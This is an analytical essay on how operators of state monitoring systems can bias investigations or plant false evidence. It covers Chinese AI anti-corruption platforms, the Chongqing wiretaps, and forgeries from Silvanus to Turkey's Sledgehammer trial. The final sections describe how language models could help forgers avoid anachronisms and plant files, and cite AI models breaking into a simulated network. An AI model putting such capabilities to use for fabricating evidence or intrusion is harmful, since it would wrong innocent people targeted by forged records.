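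Which databases an operator links determines which offences the system can detect. The village official in Ningbo drew a subsidy and unemployment benefit at the same time. According to the commentary on 凤凰网, the two payments sat in separate departments' records, and each looked compliant on its own. The offence became visible only when a model combined the records. An operator who links land and construction records this year and leaves hospital purchasing for later will catch officials who take bribes from builders and miss those who take them from drug companies. If one faction is strong in construction and the other in health, this order favours the health faction, but it will look like ordinary project planning.

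Some offices may be exempt from monitoring. A security ministry can reasonably object to putting its officers' travel and bank records into a shared database, but exempting it also protects any faction that is strong there. A system that covers only a list of fields, as Zhejiang's does, can have the same effect, because whoever chooses the fields can leave some out.

Access rules determine who may look up whom. If an inspector needs a superior's permission to query anyone above a certain rank, the superior can approve searches of rivals and block searches of friends. Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist whom 吕 interviewed, wants clear permission controls and a record of every operation, mainly to prevent improper searches and leaks. Such a record would also help a ruler detect selective scrutiny, but he would have to compare it with a full list of officials, because those who were never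 searched would not appear in it.

Someone then has to decide which alerts deserve an inquiry. In Wuhan, the system that monitors housing repair funds produced 260 alerts between August and the start of November 2026, and inspectors turned 65 of them into leads. They opened cases against 107 people and had punished 57, according to the same commentary on 凤凰网. One inquiry, into a building company that had taken on repairs at 116 housing estates in five years with a handful of employees and no construction team, led to cases against nine public employees within a month. The commentary gives no outcome for the other 195 alerts. Many may have been duplicates, harmless errors or matters still waiting for attention, but the totals would be the same if an official had closed the alerts about his friends.

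This decision becomes more important as automated searching gets cheaper. 吕 reports that by June 2026 a model in Hefei had gone through more than 200,000 bidding documents and helped the police solve 324 bid-rigging cases. An inspectorate with such a tool can hardly claim that it lacked the staff to look at a particular tender, but it can still say it had too few people to follow up a particular alert.

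An operator can also help a friend by warning him. The city system that rates the "political ecology" of Party committees quickly sends graded warnings to the units it monitors. An office can use a warning to correct an honest mistake or to prepare a false explanation. An operator who controls the timing and detail of warnings can favor some offices by warning them sooner or telling them more.

### The system that stayed away from the powerful

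An earlier Chinese system, which its researchers called "Zero Trust", involved several of these choices. Stephen Chen described it in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off for being too efficient?* (South China Morning Post, 2019). The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the system with the Party's internal control bodies. It could draw on more than 150 protected databases in central and local government, and it mapped officials' social relationships in several layers.

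The system looked for events such as an unusual rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official or one of the official's relatives or friends. It then calculated how likely the event was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if that likelihood passed a set level. Disciplinary officials had spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns by hand to train it. One researcher said it was usually right about who was corrupt but bad at explaining how it had reached its conclusion, so a person had to work closely with it.

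Since 2012, it had caught 8,721 officials for offences including embezzlement, abuse of power and nepotism. But it ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, and these were relatively poor and far from the centres of power. Another researcher told Chen that the aim was to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones. There is no sign that a faction made this choice to hurt another. Still, a ruler who looked only at the results would have learned a lot about corruption in places like Mayang, a remote county in Hunan, but nothing about corruption among people with connections in Beijing.

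Some of the 8,721 went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. A computer scientist on the project said that after an alert, a superior could contact the person and perhaps stop him from making bigger mistakes. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, insisted that the main purpose was to "save" officials at an early stage. This approach may be humane and even good policy, but it also lets a superior decide who is privately warned and who is prosecuted.

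By the time Chen wrote, Mayang, Huaihua and Li county, all in Hunan, had switched the system off. Zhang said his office was one of the few still using it and was under enormous pressure. The system was still running in Xiushui, in Jiangxi province, but some officials questioned whether it could lawfully search sensitive databases, since no law or regulation authorised a computer to do so. A discipline official there said nobody in government had been willing to hand over data, though they usually complied "with a bit of pressure".

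The headline's suggestion that officials got rid of the system because it worked too well is plausible but unproven. It rests largely on accounts from the researchers who built the system, most of them unnamed, who had an obvious interest in that explanation. None of the local authorities answered Chen's questions. Officials might have dropped the system for other reasons, such as cost, legal doubts or too many false alarms, and the article doesn't say how many false alarms there were. Nobody seems to have reported since then what happened to the remaining installations. The Party kept the general idea, and two years later Zhejiang launched the much larger system that its own inspectors run.

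### Whom China's campaign has caught

Caixin's *China Campaign Against Graft Is Targeting More Senior Officials* (2026) reports that Chinese inspectors opened 245,000 cases in the first three months of 2026. Thirty involved officials of provincial or ministerial rank, up from 13 in the same months of 2025. Senior officials may have become more corrupt, or inspectors may have looked harder at them. We can't tell which from the count, for the same reason that the ruler in the example couldn't interpret his 43 files.

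Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing officials with different connections. Their studies mostly cover the years before AI systems were widespread, so they are evidence about how people choose targets, whatever tools they use.

*Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Lorentzen and Lu, 2018) examines the first phase of Xi Jinping's campaign, from late 2012 to 2015. It covers the 322 people who sat on the Party's provincial standing committees in 2012, just before Xi took over, and records their possible ties to him: the same home province, the same university or a shared workplace. None of the 41 people with at least one such tie fell in the campaign, while 27 of the other 281 did. At that rate, about four of the 41 would have fallen.

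A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the numbers are small, and if even one of the 41 had fallen, chance would have been a fairly good explanation. A shared birthplace also doesn't prove that two people know each other. And Xi may have surrounded himself with cleaner officials, though Lorentzen and Lu doubt this, citing reports of his family's wealth.

They found no clear protection for people with ties to the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out some protection. The people most at risk were associates of three senior figures: Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the security services; Ling Jihua, an adviser to the previous leader; and Su Rong, who had run Jiangxi province.

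Lorentzen and Lu also found good evidence that the campaign went after real corruption, even though that pattern might look like a factional purge. In 2012, before the campaign began, the World Bank asked 2,700 private firms in 23 cities how much various problems obstructed their business. Cities where firms complained more about corruption, courts and permits later had more indictments. Excluding Guangzhou, an outlier, cities that scored one point higher on the five-point scale for corruption had about 11 more indictments on average, though the estimate is rough because it covers so few cities. The survey is valuable because its answers came from businesses and not from inspectors, so selective scrutiny could not have shaped them.

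Lorentzen and Lu also looked at the careers of 486 mayors and city party secretaries. Some had won promotion despite weak economic growth and without having worked in the provincial general office, a common route to higher posts. These officials were roughly 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to be indicted than other promoted officials, though the statistical support for this difference is borderline. The average risk was about 11%. Lorentzen and Lu think many of these officials had bought their posts or joined in their superiors' corruption.

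The two-faction example helps show a problem with another of their tests. They report that in the three provinces linked to Zhou, Ling and Su, officials in more corrupt cities were more likely to be promoted, but they measured a city's corruption by counting later indictments there. If inspectors searched some cities harder because of who had worked in them, those cities would look more corrupt even if they were not.

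Provincial party secretaries more closely resemble the factions in this report's title, since they can choose targets in their own provinces while a more powerful patron competes in Beijing. They control the pay and promotion of local discipline officials, and before Xi's campaign they could largely decide whom those officials investigated. In *Weapons of the Powerful*, Zhu and Zhang (2016) tested whether the secretaries used this power against one another. They counted the officials of county rank or above whom prosecutors investigated each year in 31 provinces from 1996 to 2012, and inferred factional ties to the Party's top leaders from shared birthplaces, schools and workplaces.

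When a secretary with a strong patron replaced one from a rival strong faction, investigations rose by 13 to 17 a year, or 15% to 20% above the average of 83. Zhu and Zhang compared each province with itself over time and allowed for national trends, so lasting differences between provinces can't explain the result. Several details fit the idea that new secretaries were dismantling a rival's network:

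- Investigations did not rise before the handover. They rose clearly from the third year after it, by 24 to 32 a year, perhaps because a newcomer needs time to gain control of the investigators and collect evidence.
- When the new secretary belonged to the same faction as the old one, investigations fell by 10 to 15 a year, though only the larger estimate was statistically significant.
- When a newcomer from a rival faction had already worked in the province, and so had a network of his own there, the increase almost disappeared.

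The study's weakness is that it counts the officials under investigation without identifying their patrons. Zhu and Zhang infer that the extra cases involved the previous secretary's people, but a new secretary with no local friends might investigate more officials of every kind. They also acknowledge that the logic may differ under Xi, who gave the central inspectors much more power.

Newer work suggests that favouritism can come after the decision to investigate. Trinh (2025), in *The Factional Logic of Political Protection in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared Party investigations in China and Vietnam. Chinese provinces whose party secretaries had ties to the national leader faced investigations as often as other provinces, but the cases took longer and ended in milder punishments. In Vietnam, provinces with such ties faced fewer investigations, but the ties made no visible difference once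 a case had begun. Trinh argues that this is because Vietnamese officials can switch factions more easily, so a leader has to protect his followers better to keep them.

This finding and the 41 untouched officials in Lorentzen and Lu's data could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Lorentzen and Lu looked at individuals who might know Xi, while Trinh looked at everyone under investigation in a province whose secretary might know the leader. A well-connected secretary could escape investigation while his subordinates get slow and lenient inquiries. The Chinese pattern is harder for a ruler to notice when checking his operators for bias, since a simple count of investigations would look fair.

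Publicity can add to the bias. Ji Yeon Hong and Leo Yang examined 14 years of reporting by more than 100 Chinese media outlets on officials under investigation. They found that provincial officials used the press to draw attention to cases against their rivals, and did so more when they had access to top leaders (University of Michigan, *China's Communist Party officials used press coverage*).

Qian and Tang reject the political reading of Xi's campaign. They argue that it is a genuine effort to protect the regime's long-term legitimacy and make officials obey Party discipline, not a means of suppressing opponents. A good deal of evidence supports their account of its aims, but it doesn't rule out the suppression of opponents, because a campaign can punish only guilty people and still be factional, as the operator's was in the example. Lorentzen and Lu themselves conclude that the campaign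 both strengthened the Party and consolidated Xi's power.

They also could not find a single publicly announced investigation that had ended in dropped charges or exoneration. If that is typical, an official's fate is more or less settled once inspectors announce his case. Much then depends on whom they choose to investigate, and the most useful thing a patron can do is keep them from starting.

### The Chongqing wiretaps

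Zhu and Zhang's most prominent example of a secretary attacking his predecessor's network is Bo Xilai. In 2007 he succeeded Wang Yang in Chongqing, a south-western city with the rank of a province. Both men were contenders for the Politburo Standing Committee. Bo launched a fierce campaign against organised crime and corruption, and many observers suspected that he also meant it to discredit Wang.

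The campaign involved extensive surveillance. *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* (Ansfield and Johnson, 2012), a New York Times article, reported that Bo and his police chief, Wang Lijun, had built a state-financed system to bug telephones and the internet. Its official purpose was to fight crime and keep the city stable. Businessmen who feared the police took the batteries out of their phones and wrote notes to one another instead. Li Zhuang, a Beijing lawyer with a client in Chongqing, telephoned the client's wife to arrange a meeting at a hospital, and the Chongqing police were waiting for him on the outskirts of Beijing, about 900 miles from Chongqing.

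Bo then reportedly turned the system on his superiors, apparently to learn what they thought of him. In August 2011, Ma Wen, the minister of supervision and a senior anti-corruption official, was visiting Chongqing and spoke to Hu Jintao, then China's leader, over a high-security line from the state guesthouse. Special devices detected a tap on the call. Ansfield and Johnson don't say what the devices were or who operated them. Two journalists told them about another interception that year, of a conversation between Hu's office and Liu Guanglei, whom Wang had replaced as police chief. A political analyst said Bo had tried to tap nearly every high-ranking leader who came to the city, including Zhou Yongkang, who was said to favour Bo as his successor.

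Nearly a dozen people with Party ties confirmed the wiretapping to the reporters, all anonymously because they feared retribution. By then Bo had lost his posts, and people in the Party had reason to make him look as dangerous as possible. The Party's public version of his fall left out the wiretapping. Some details are third-hand, such as those about the visiting leaders, which the analyst had heard from a colonel over dinner. *Ousted Leader Bo Xilai Reported to Have Wiretapped China's President*, Warner's report for the American broadcaster PBS, relays the newspaper's account without independently confirming it. Given the number of sources, some tapping of leaders probably took place. It is less certain who ordered each tap, since Bo and Wang had good reason to blame each other.

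If the account is broadly right, extending the surveillance from gangsters to the head of state required no new equipment, only more names on the list of targets. An official in Beijing who reviewed the budget would have seen a city spending money to fight crime. Wang gave the central authorities a more direct warning well before he fled to an American consulate in February 2012. He sent the Party's discipline commission two complaints, one anonymous and one under his own name, accusing Bo of ordering the wiretapping of central leaders. The commission declined to investigate Bo at the time.

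Bo was also a target. He discovered that Wang, who ran the system for him, had been tapping him and his wife.

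## Putting false evidence into the file

Selective scrutiny only works on rivals who have done something wrong. An operator who wants to remove an honest general, or a corrupt one who has hidden the evidence, has to fabricate some. This is riskier than a biased search, because somebody may later prove that a record is forged. Forgers have still brought down generals and princes, and some of the mistakes they made on paper also appear in forged digital files.

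### The letters of Silvanus

In 355 the Roman emperor Constantius II was at Milan while Silvanus, his infantry commander, fought raiders in Gaul. Silvanus was a Frank by descent. Arbitio, his rival at court, had pressed for him to get this dangerous posting.

A minor official named Dynamius, who managed the emperor's pack animals, had asked Silvanus for letters of recommendation and kept them. According to Ammianus Marcellinus's *Res Gestae*, he wiped off the text with a sponge, left the signature, and wrote a new message above it. Silvanus now appeared to be hinting to friends inside and outside the palace that he would soon be emperor and wanted their help. Dynamius was rumoured to have three senior accomplices, including the praetorian prefect Lampadius, one of the empire's highest officials. Lampadius waited until Constantius was alone and handed him the forged letters, hoping to be rewarded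 for his vigilance. The letters were read to the emperor's council, and orders went out to imprison the officers named in them.

The forgery was discovered because Dynamius wanted more proof. He sent another letter, in the names of Silvanus and a guards commander called Malarichus, to the officer in charge of the armoury at Cremona, telling him to get everything ready. The officer didn't understand the letter, so he sent it back to Malarichus and asked for a plain explanation. Malarichus, who had already protested that Silvanus was innocent, now gathered the other Franks at court and raised an outcry. Constantius ordered an inquiry. An official named Florentius examined the script closely and saw faint traces of the words that Dynamius had sponged away.

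The inquiry cleared the accused officers but left the plotters largely unpunished. Ammian's *The History, 15.5*, an older translation of the same work, describes how the prefect's friends got him acquitted, how a former treasurer confessed under torture, and how Dynamius became governor of Etruria.

Silvanus, at Cologne, knew none of this. Friends told him that the agent the court had sent to fetch him, chosen on Arbitio's advice, was bullying his dependants as if he were already condemned. He also knew how easily Constantius believed accusations. He thought of fleeing to the Franks across the Rhine, but a fellow officer told him they would kill or sell him, so he declared himself emperor. Williams (2024), in *Writers, Rascals and Rebels*, points out that he rebelled without knowing that Constantius had accepted his innocence. Constantius then sent another general, Ursicinus, who pretended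 to support Silvanus while his agents bribed soldiers to kill him.

Ammianus Marcellinus was one of the officers who went with Ursicinus, so he knew the end of the story at first hand, but he admits that part of the beginning was rumour. He had also helped to kill Silvanus by a trick, and may have preferred to blame forgers at court. Williams shows that Ammianus also shortened the timeline for effect. In his account, news of the revolt seems to reach Milan almost at once, although a messenger would have needed at least three or four days.

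If the account is broadly right, the forgery did not hold up as evidence but still destroyed Silvanus. It also made the accusation against him look true afterwards, so anyone compiling a list of disloyal generals in 356 would have included him. A program trained on such a list would treat whatever he had in common with other generals as a sign of treason.

### Figurines in the crown prince's palace

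Emperor Wu had ruled Han China for about fifty years when he fell ill in the summer of 91 BCE. He believed that people close to him had caused the illness by sorcery. Jiang Chong, an official who had won the emperor's trust by informing on the heir of a subordinate king, took charge of the search for those responsible.

Jiang had reason to fear the crown prince, Liu Ju. He had once caught the prince's servants driving on a road reserved for the emperor, confiscated their chariots and reported them. Liu Ju would become Jiang's master when the old emperor died. Zhang (2021), in *Witchcraft and Witch-hunting in the Later Years of Emperor Wu’s Reign*, recounts what happened next from the *Hanshu*, the dynasty's official history. Jiang told the emperor that there were signs of sorcery in the palace. He started with palace women whom the emperor seldom favoured, moved on to the empress, and finally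 had his men dig at the crown prince's residence. There they found wooden figurines of the kind people buried to curse someone.

The passage Zhang quotes doesn't explain who put the figurines there. Jiang may have planted them, which would fit his motive. Or somebody in the prince's household may have buried them, since sorcery was common at the time and the emperor himself believed in it. Zhang doubts that a single conspiracy explains the whole affair, which had begun the year before with a prisoner's accusations against the chancellor's family. A buried figurine has the same weakness as evidence as a file on a hard drive, because finding it on a man's property doesn't prove that he put it there.

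Liu Ju couldn't reach his father to explain and didn't expect to be able to prove his innocence. He seized Jiang and watched his execution. The emperor took this for rebellion and sent troops. Five days of fighting in the capital killed tens of thousands of people. The empress died, and the prince escaped but killed himself some months later when his pursuers found him.

Pleas on the prince's behalf changed the emperor's mind, not any discovery about the figurines. A local elder named Mao wrote to the emperor that Jiang's slander had driven the prince to take up arms to save himself. The letter moved the emperor, but he didn't call off the hunt. After the prince's death, an official named Ju Qianqiu made a similar plea and added that a white-haired old man had taught him the words in a dream. This plea worked, and the emperor promoted Ju, executed Jiang's whole family, punished men he had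 earlier rewarded for hunting down his son, and built a palace in his son's memory, though he never declared the prince innocent.

By then, anyone could use the accusation against an enemy. Liu Quli, the chancellor who had led the emperor's troops against the prince, was executed in 90 BCE after a palace official reported that his wife had hired sorcerers to curse the emperor.

### General Fritsch and Captain Frisch

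In 1938, the men who brought down Werner von Fritsch, the commander-in-chief of the German army, used a real accusation against somebody else, so they didn't need to forge a document.

Otto Schmidt, a convicted blackmailer, had told the police that he had caught an officer with a male prostitute in Berlin in 1933 and extorted money from him. Sex between men was a crime in Germany. The officer was a retired cavalry captain, Achim von Frisch, but the police file named him as General von Fritsch. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and the police, took the file to Hitler in 1936. Hitler refused to act on it and ordered Himmler to destroy it, but Himmler's deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, kept enough of the material to reconstruct it. Heydrich's office supposedly also forged a dossier against the Soviet marshal Tukhachevsky.

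The chance came in January 1938, just after the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, married a woman who turned out to have a police record for posing for pornographic photographs. Hitler had been a witness at the wedding and felt humiliated. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, wanted Blomberg's post, but Fritsch was the obvious successor. Göring brought Hitler both the evidence against Blomberg and the file on Fritsch.

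On 26 January Hitler confronted Fritsch with Schmidt in the Reich Chancellery. Schmidt said he recognised Fritsch. Fritsch gave his word of honour that the story was false, but Hitler didn't accept it. Within days Fritsch had lost his command. Hitler abolished the war ministry, took direct control of the armed forces, and retired or transferred dozens of senior officers. Göring got a field marshal's rank instead of the ministry he had wanted.

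Fritsch's lawyer and the army's investigators then looked for other officers who fitted Schmidt's story, as the police should have done. They found Captain Frisch, who admitted that he was the man. The secret police had already visited him in January, so some of Heydrich's people had probably known of the mix-up. Göring presided over Fritsch's military trial in March and cross-examined Schmidt sternly now that the case was lost. Schmidt admitted that he had lied and the court acquitted Fritsch, but Hitler did not give Fritsch his job back.

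Many accounts treat the affair as a plot by Göring, Himmler and Heydrich. Karl-Heinz Janssen and Fritz Tobias argued in *Der Sturz der Generäle* (1994) that careless police work and improvisation explain more of it. The two explanations can overlap, because an operator who notices a mistake about a rival can choose to let it stand. He doesn't have to forge anything, and he has an excuse if someone finds out.

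Software that merges records from many agencies makes more mistakes of this kind than a clerk would because it merges so many more records. Identity numbers prevent most mix-ups between people with similar names. But informers' reports, intercepted calls and company papers often give only a name, so someone has to decide whose file they belong in.

### Turkey's army and the Gülen movement

The best-documented digital case comes from Turkey. Its armed forces saw themselves as guardians of a secular state, and between 1960 and 1997 they overthrew or forced out four governments. In 2002 the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had Islamist roots, won a general election, a result many commanders disliked. The party's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, became prime minister the next year.

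The AKP was allied with the Gülen movement, the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who lived in the United States from 1999 until his death in 2024. They ran schools, newspapers, companies and a bank, and many made careers in the police and the courts. The movement described itself as a civil-society group with no political aims. In 2009 the American embassy in Ankara reported that it couldn't confirm that Gülenists controlled the national police, but had met nobody who disputed it. Turkey later built the FETÖ-Meter to find the movement's followers among its officers.

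Here the Gülenists were the faction, the police and prosecutors were the operators, and the generals were the rivals. Erdoğan was the ruler, but he was an elected prime minister in a country with opposition newspapers and working courts, so the forgers also had to persuade judges and the public.

### Sledgehammer

In January 2010 the newspaper Taraf published what it said were army plans from 2003 for a coup called Sledgehammer (Balyoz in Turkish). The plotters supposedly meant to bomb mosques, shoot down a Turkish jet and blame others, and arrest politicians and journalists named on lists. Their supposed leader was Çetin Doğan, a retired general who had commanded the First Army in Istanbul.

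*The Plot Against the Generals* (Rodrik, 2014) is the most detailed account. Dani Rodrik, an economist, is General Doğan's son-in-law, and he and his wife, Pınar Doğan, spent four years trying to prove the documents false, so his reading of people's motives needs some caution. The technical findings matter more because other people could check them.

An anonymous informant had supplied the incriminating plans on two CDs, along with genuine discs, papers and voice recordings that somebody had taken from the army. The recordings came from a March 2003 seminar, chaired by Doğan, about how the First Army would respond to an imaginary crisis that included an Islamist uprising. Some speakers broke military rules by naming real AKP officials. The recordings were authentic and embarrassing, so they made the rest of the package easier to believe. But 313 of the eventual 365 defendants hadn't attended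 the seminar, and their names appeared only in the disputed files.

In late 2010, after another anonymous tip, prosecutors searched the naval base at Gölcük. They found ten sacks of discarded material under the floor of the intelligence unit, and in them was a hard drive with more of the plans. The drive seemed to answer the objection that nobody could trace the original CDs to a military computer.

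The defendants and their families found several kinds of mistake.

- The documents contained facts from the future. One listed a drug company under a name it took only after an Italian firm bought it in 2008. Another proposed to work with an organisation founded in 2006.
- Some defendants could show that they had been abroad, or hundreds of miles away, when the documents had them preparing plans.
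- The handwriting on the CDs resembled that of one of the accused officers because someone had copied individual letters from his notebook by machine.
- Many of the files contained traces of Office 2007, a version of Microsoft's software that did not exist in 2003.

The traces of Office 2007 were the most damaging, because they didn't depend on anyone's memory or on what the plans described. Whoever made the files had saved them in an older format, and their visible dates and fonts suited 2003. But Office 2007 leaves references inside a file to its new default font, Calibri, and to its own data formats. These remain when a user saves the file in an older format, and an examiner can find them in the raw data. *New evidence of forgery in the Sledgehammer case* (2012), a post on the family's blog, Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler, quotes the report of Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics firm.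 Arsenal found forged dates on at least 76 documents and concluded that nobody could have made the two CDs before mid-2006. Florentius had caught Dynamius in a similar way, by finding what lay underneath the text.

### The court's explanation

In March 2012 a software engineer among the accused officers told the court about Office 2007, and the defence backed him with reports from American, German and Turkish specialists. That September the court convicted about 325 officers. Doğan and the former heads of the navy and air force got 20 years each.

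The judges answered the forensic evidence in a 1,435-page ruling. Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces* quotes the key passage, in which the judges wrote that if somebody uses a Word document from a 2003 CD on a computer with Office 2007, it will look as if he had saved it in 2007. They added that experts had verified this.

That explanation doesn't work, because opening a file on a finished CD can't change what is on the disc, and the examiners had read the discs' own contents. The traces could have got there only if someone had worked on the files in Office 2007 before burning them to a CD, so the CD did not date from 2003. Rodrik makes a similar objection and adds that the judges cited unnamed "open sources". Some supporters of the trial suggested that the plotters had updated their plans over the years. That would explain a company's new name,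 but not why the plotters then put false dates on everything, or why the plans still assigned tasks to the officers who were in post in 2003.

The ruling had other weak points. The judges attributed the coup's failure to Doğan's heart surgery in May 2003 and his retirement that August. The indictment had credited the former head of the land forces with stopping the coup, yet the judges refused to call him as a witness.

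An appeal court upheld 237 of the sentences in October 2013, without discussing the Office 2007 problem. The politics changed over the following months, as the AKP and the Gülenists fell out and prosecutors close to the movement opened a corruption inquiry into AKP officials and Erdoğan's son. In June 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had violated the defendants' rights, and those still in prison went free.

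At the retrial, a team of experts reported that someone had added files to the Gölcük hard drive after 28 July 2009 and given them false dates, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Key evidence in Turkey’s Balyoz coup case fabricated*. On 31 March 2015 the prosecutor asked the court to acquit all 236 defendants, and it did. The prosecutor also wanted a criminal complaint against the people who had fabricated the data, according to Şahin (2015) in *Court acquits all 236 suspects in Sledgehammer coup trial*. Mehmet Baransu, the Taraf reporter who had received the documents, was by then in custody on charges of inventing evidence.

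The reason to believe the 2015 acquittals is that a document supposedly from 2003 used Calibri, a font not yet available to the public that year. That evidence holds whoever is in power. The verdict alone proves no more than the earlier convictions did, because by 2015 the government wanted acquittals as much as it had once welcomed convictions. A correct analysis had reached the court six months before the convictions, but the court convicted anyway.

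### The forged memo at Kayseri

It is less certain who made the Sledgehammer files. Rodrik blames Gülenists, mainly because of who ran the investigations, which newspapers defended them and whom they targeted. His best direct evidence comes from a smaller case.

In March 2009 investigators caught a non-commissioned officer planting documents on a computer at an air base in Kayseri, in central Turkey. In a handwritten account, he said a contact from the Gülen movement had given him a USB drive with two forged memos in the base commander's name and told him to enter them into the base's document management system under another soldier's name and password. He said the contact had threatened to report him to his superiors for his links to the movement if he refused. One memo was a real document with some lines removed, so that the commander seemed to have blacklisted local restaurants. The other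 asked staff to help an officer jailed on charges of belonging to an underground nationalist network.

Officials will tend to assume that a forged memo is real once it is in the official system with a user name and a date, whereas they would need convincing if it arrived in an envelope. An operator could then pass the forgery up to the ruler in good faith.

Newspapers close to the movement reported that Colonel Zeki Üçok, the military prosecutor who took the confession, had obtained it by torture. Later they reported that he had used hypnosis. A court convicted him, relying partly on a medical report written a year afterwards. The report found only that the symptoms of the man who had confessed would be consistent with hypnosis if the court decided that hypnosis had taken place. The man who had planted the memos went back to work. Üçok also became a defendant in the Sledgehammer case and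 spent almost five years in prison.

### Who gained, and what Erdoğan knew

Every officer the trials removed left a vacancy, and the people best placed to fill it were those the prosecutors had left alone. It is harder to show how many of the replacements were Gülenists. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fetullah Gülen and FETÖ* claims that doctors loyal to the movement used false medical reports to discharge about 500 military pilots over six years, clearing the way for Gülenist pilots. It also reports that a prosecutor confessed to naming a senior general in a 2006 bombing indictment, on the movement's orders, to block the general's promotion. It gives no figure for the posts that Sledgehammer emptied.

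The ministry is an interested party. It wrote the document after the attempted coup of July 2016, which the government blames on the movement, and it needed foreign governments to accept that Gülenists had taken over much of the officer corps. The document's account of Sledgehammer leaves out what Rodrik wrote about Erdoğan but repeats whole passages of his essay almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation.

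Erdoğan says he was a victim. In March 2015 he told an audience at the War Academy that Gülenist infiltrators had deceived the entire nation, and that he had never been happy about the arrest of generals he knew well. There is some truth in his account. Rumours of a coup had been common in 2003 and 2004, he had reason to believe them, and even Rodrik accepts that Erdoğan began to have doubts when prosecutors jailed his former chief of staff, İlker Başbuğ.

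But when the story broke, he had seemed to confirm that the plot was real, saying he had known of such preparations at the time. Two days before the trial began, the government replaced the presiding judge, who had made some rulings in the defendants' favour. Rodrik also says he showed the evidence of forgery to a senior minister early in the case.

Erdoğan may well have believed the documents in early 2010. By 2012 his government could easily have found out they were false, but it had little reason to check while the trials were removing generals who might have overthrown him. He turned against the prosecutors in earnest when they targeted people close to him.

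The American embassy had behaved differently in 2005, when a man with links to the movement brought it a supposed coup plan from the Turkish military. The embassy had nothing to gain from believing in the plot, so it checked the document. Eric Edelman, then the ambassador, told Rodrik that the embassy's analysts found it was forged.

### What AI does for the forger

The Sledgehammer forgers made errors that a careful forger could now avoid. Pınar Doğan found dozens of anachronisms in the documents using only a search engine, in an office thousands of miles away. A language model could check hundreds of forged pages for such errors before anyone released them. It could also imitate the style of real army correspondence. The Sledgehammer forgers apparently got this wrong, since defence lawyers complained that the plotters' supposed messages broke military conventions.

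Whereabouts are harder to get right. To invent a meeting of ten officers, a forger needs a day when all ten could have been in the same place, and any one of them may turn out to have been in hospital or abroad. Someone who runs a monitoring platform can look up where they were. The travel and phone records that a ruler collects to test his officials' loyalty would also help a forger make a false story about them fit the facts.

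Dynamius ran into trouble because his extra proof went to a man who knew nothing of any plot. Someone who forges digital records runs the same risk, since a bank keeps its own copy of a transfer and a phone company its own log of a call. It is now easy to forge five records that agree with one another, but harder to change the copies held elsewhere. Those copies protect an innocent general only if someone checks them. If the ruler's staff see only the platform's copy, more forged records make the case against him look stronger.

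Planting records from outside is also getting easier. In another of the Turkish trials, that of journalists at the website OdaTV, forensic examiners found that the incriminating files had reached the journalists' computers through malware in emails with false sender addresses. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network unaided, though nobody was actively defending it. With such a model, a faction that controls no monitoring system of its own might plant evidence in its rival's. An operator caught with forged records could also blame a hacker, and it would be hard to prove him wrong.

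The accused can use the same models to look for contradictions, and one good contradiction is enough, but they need the file first. Doğan's lawyers got copies of the Sledgehammer documents six months after the newspaper story, and waited more than a year after the search at Gölcük for a digital copy of the hard drive. An official whom Chinese inspectors detain has no right to a lawyer during the investigation, so perhaps nobody on his side will ever examine the raw data.

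### How well people and software detect synthetic evidence

The Turkish forgers didn't fake anyone's voice. Today they probably would, since a recording of a general discussing a coup is more striking than a Word file, and listeners aren't good at telling a cloned voice from a real one. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners heard short recordings of real speakers and of AI copies. They thought a copy and the original were the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

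Fake video is no easier to detect. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers and found that people judged videos correctly about 57% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. A ruler who knows his general well might do better than a volunteer in an experiment, but he might also be overconfident.

Detection software does well on the kinds of fakes it was built for and much worse on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media and elsewhere during 2024. On a standard measure of how well a program separates real from fake, the detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Newer generators have since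 overtaken the ones used in all these experiments, so listeners today would probably do worse than the figures indicate. Detectors have improved too, and it isn't obvious whether they or the generators have improved more.

Knowing whether a language model wrote a document would hardly help a ruler tell whether it was forged. Honest officials also use language models to write their reports, and a person could type a false memo by hand. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often use language models for writing are very good at recognizing AI-written text. The majority verdict of five of them was wrong on only one of 300 articles. But the Sledgehammer plans contained no synthetic text. Examiners showed that the plans were forged by checking when and on what machine someone had made the files, and that remains the better way to test a document.

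### Dismissing genuine evidence

If rulers learn that anyone can fake a recording, a guilty official can call a real one fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation kept more support than those who didn't. The tactic mostly failed against video. That may change as people get used to convincing fake videos. A ruler deciding whether to trust a general is also in a different position from a voter.

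This also happened in Turkey. Early in 2014, after Erdoğan's break with the Gülenists, someone released recordings of what seemed to be private telephone calls between him and his son. Rodrik treats them as genuine. Erdoğan called them a montage and accused the Gülenists of splicing them. That was easier to believe because many Turks now suspected the Gülenists of using forgeries in previous years to invent a coup.

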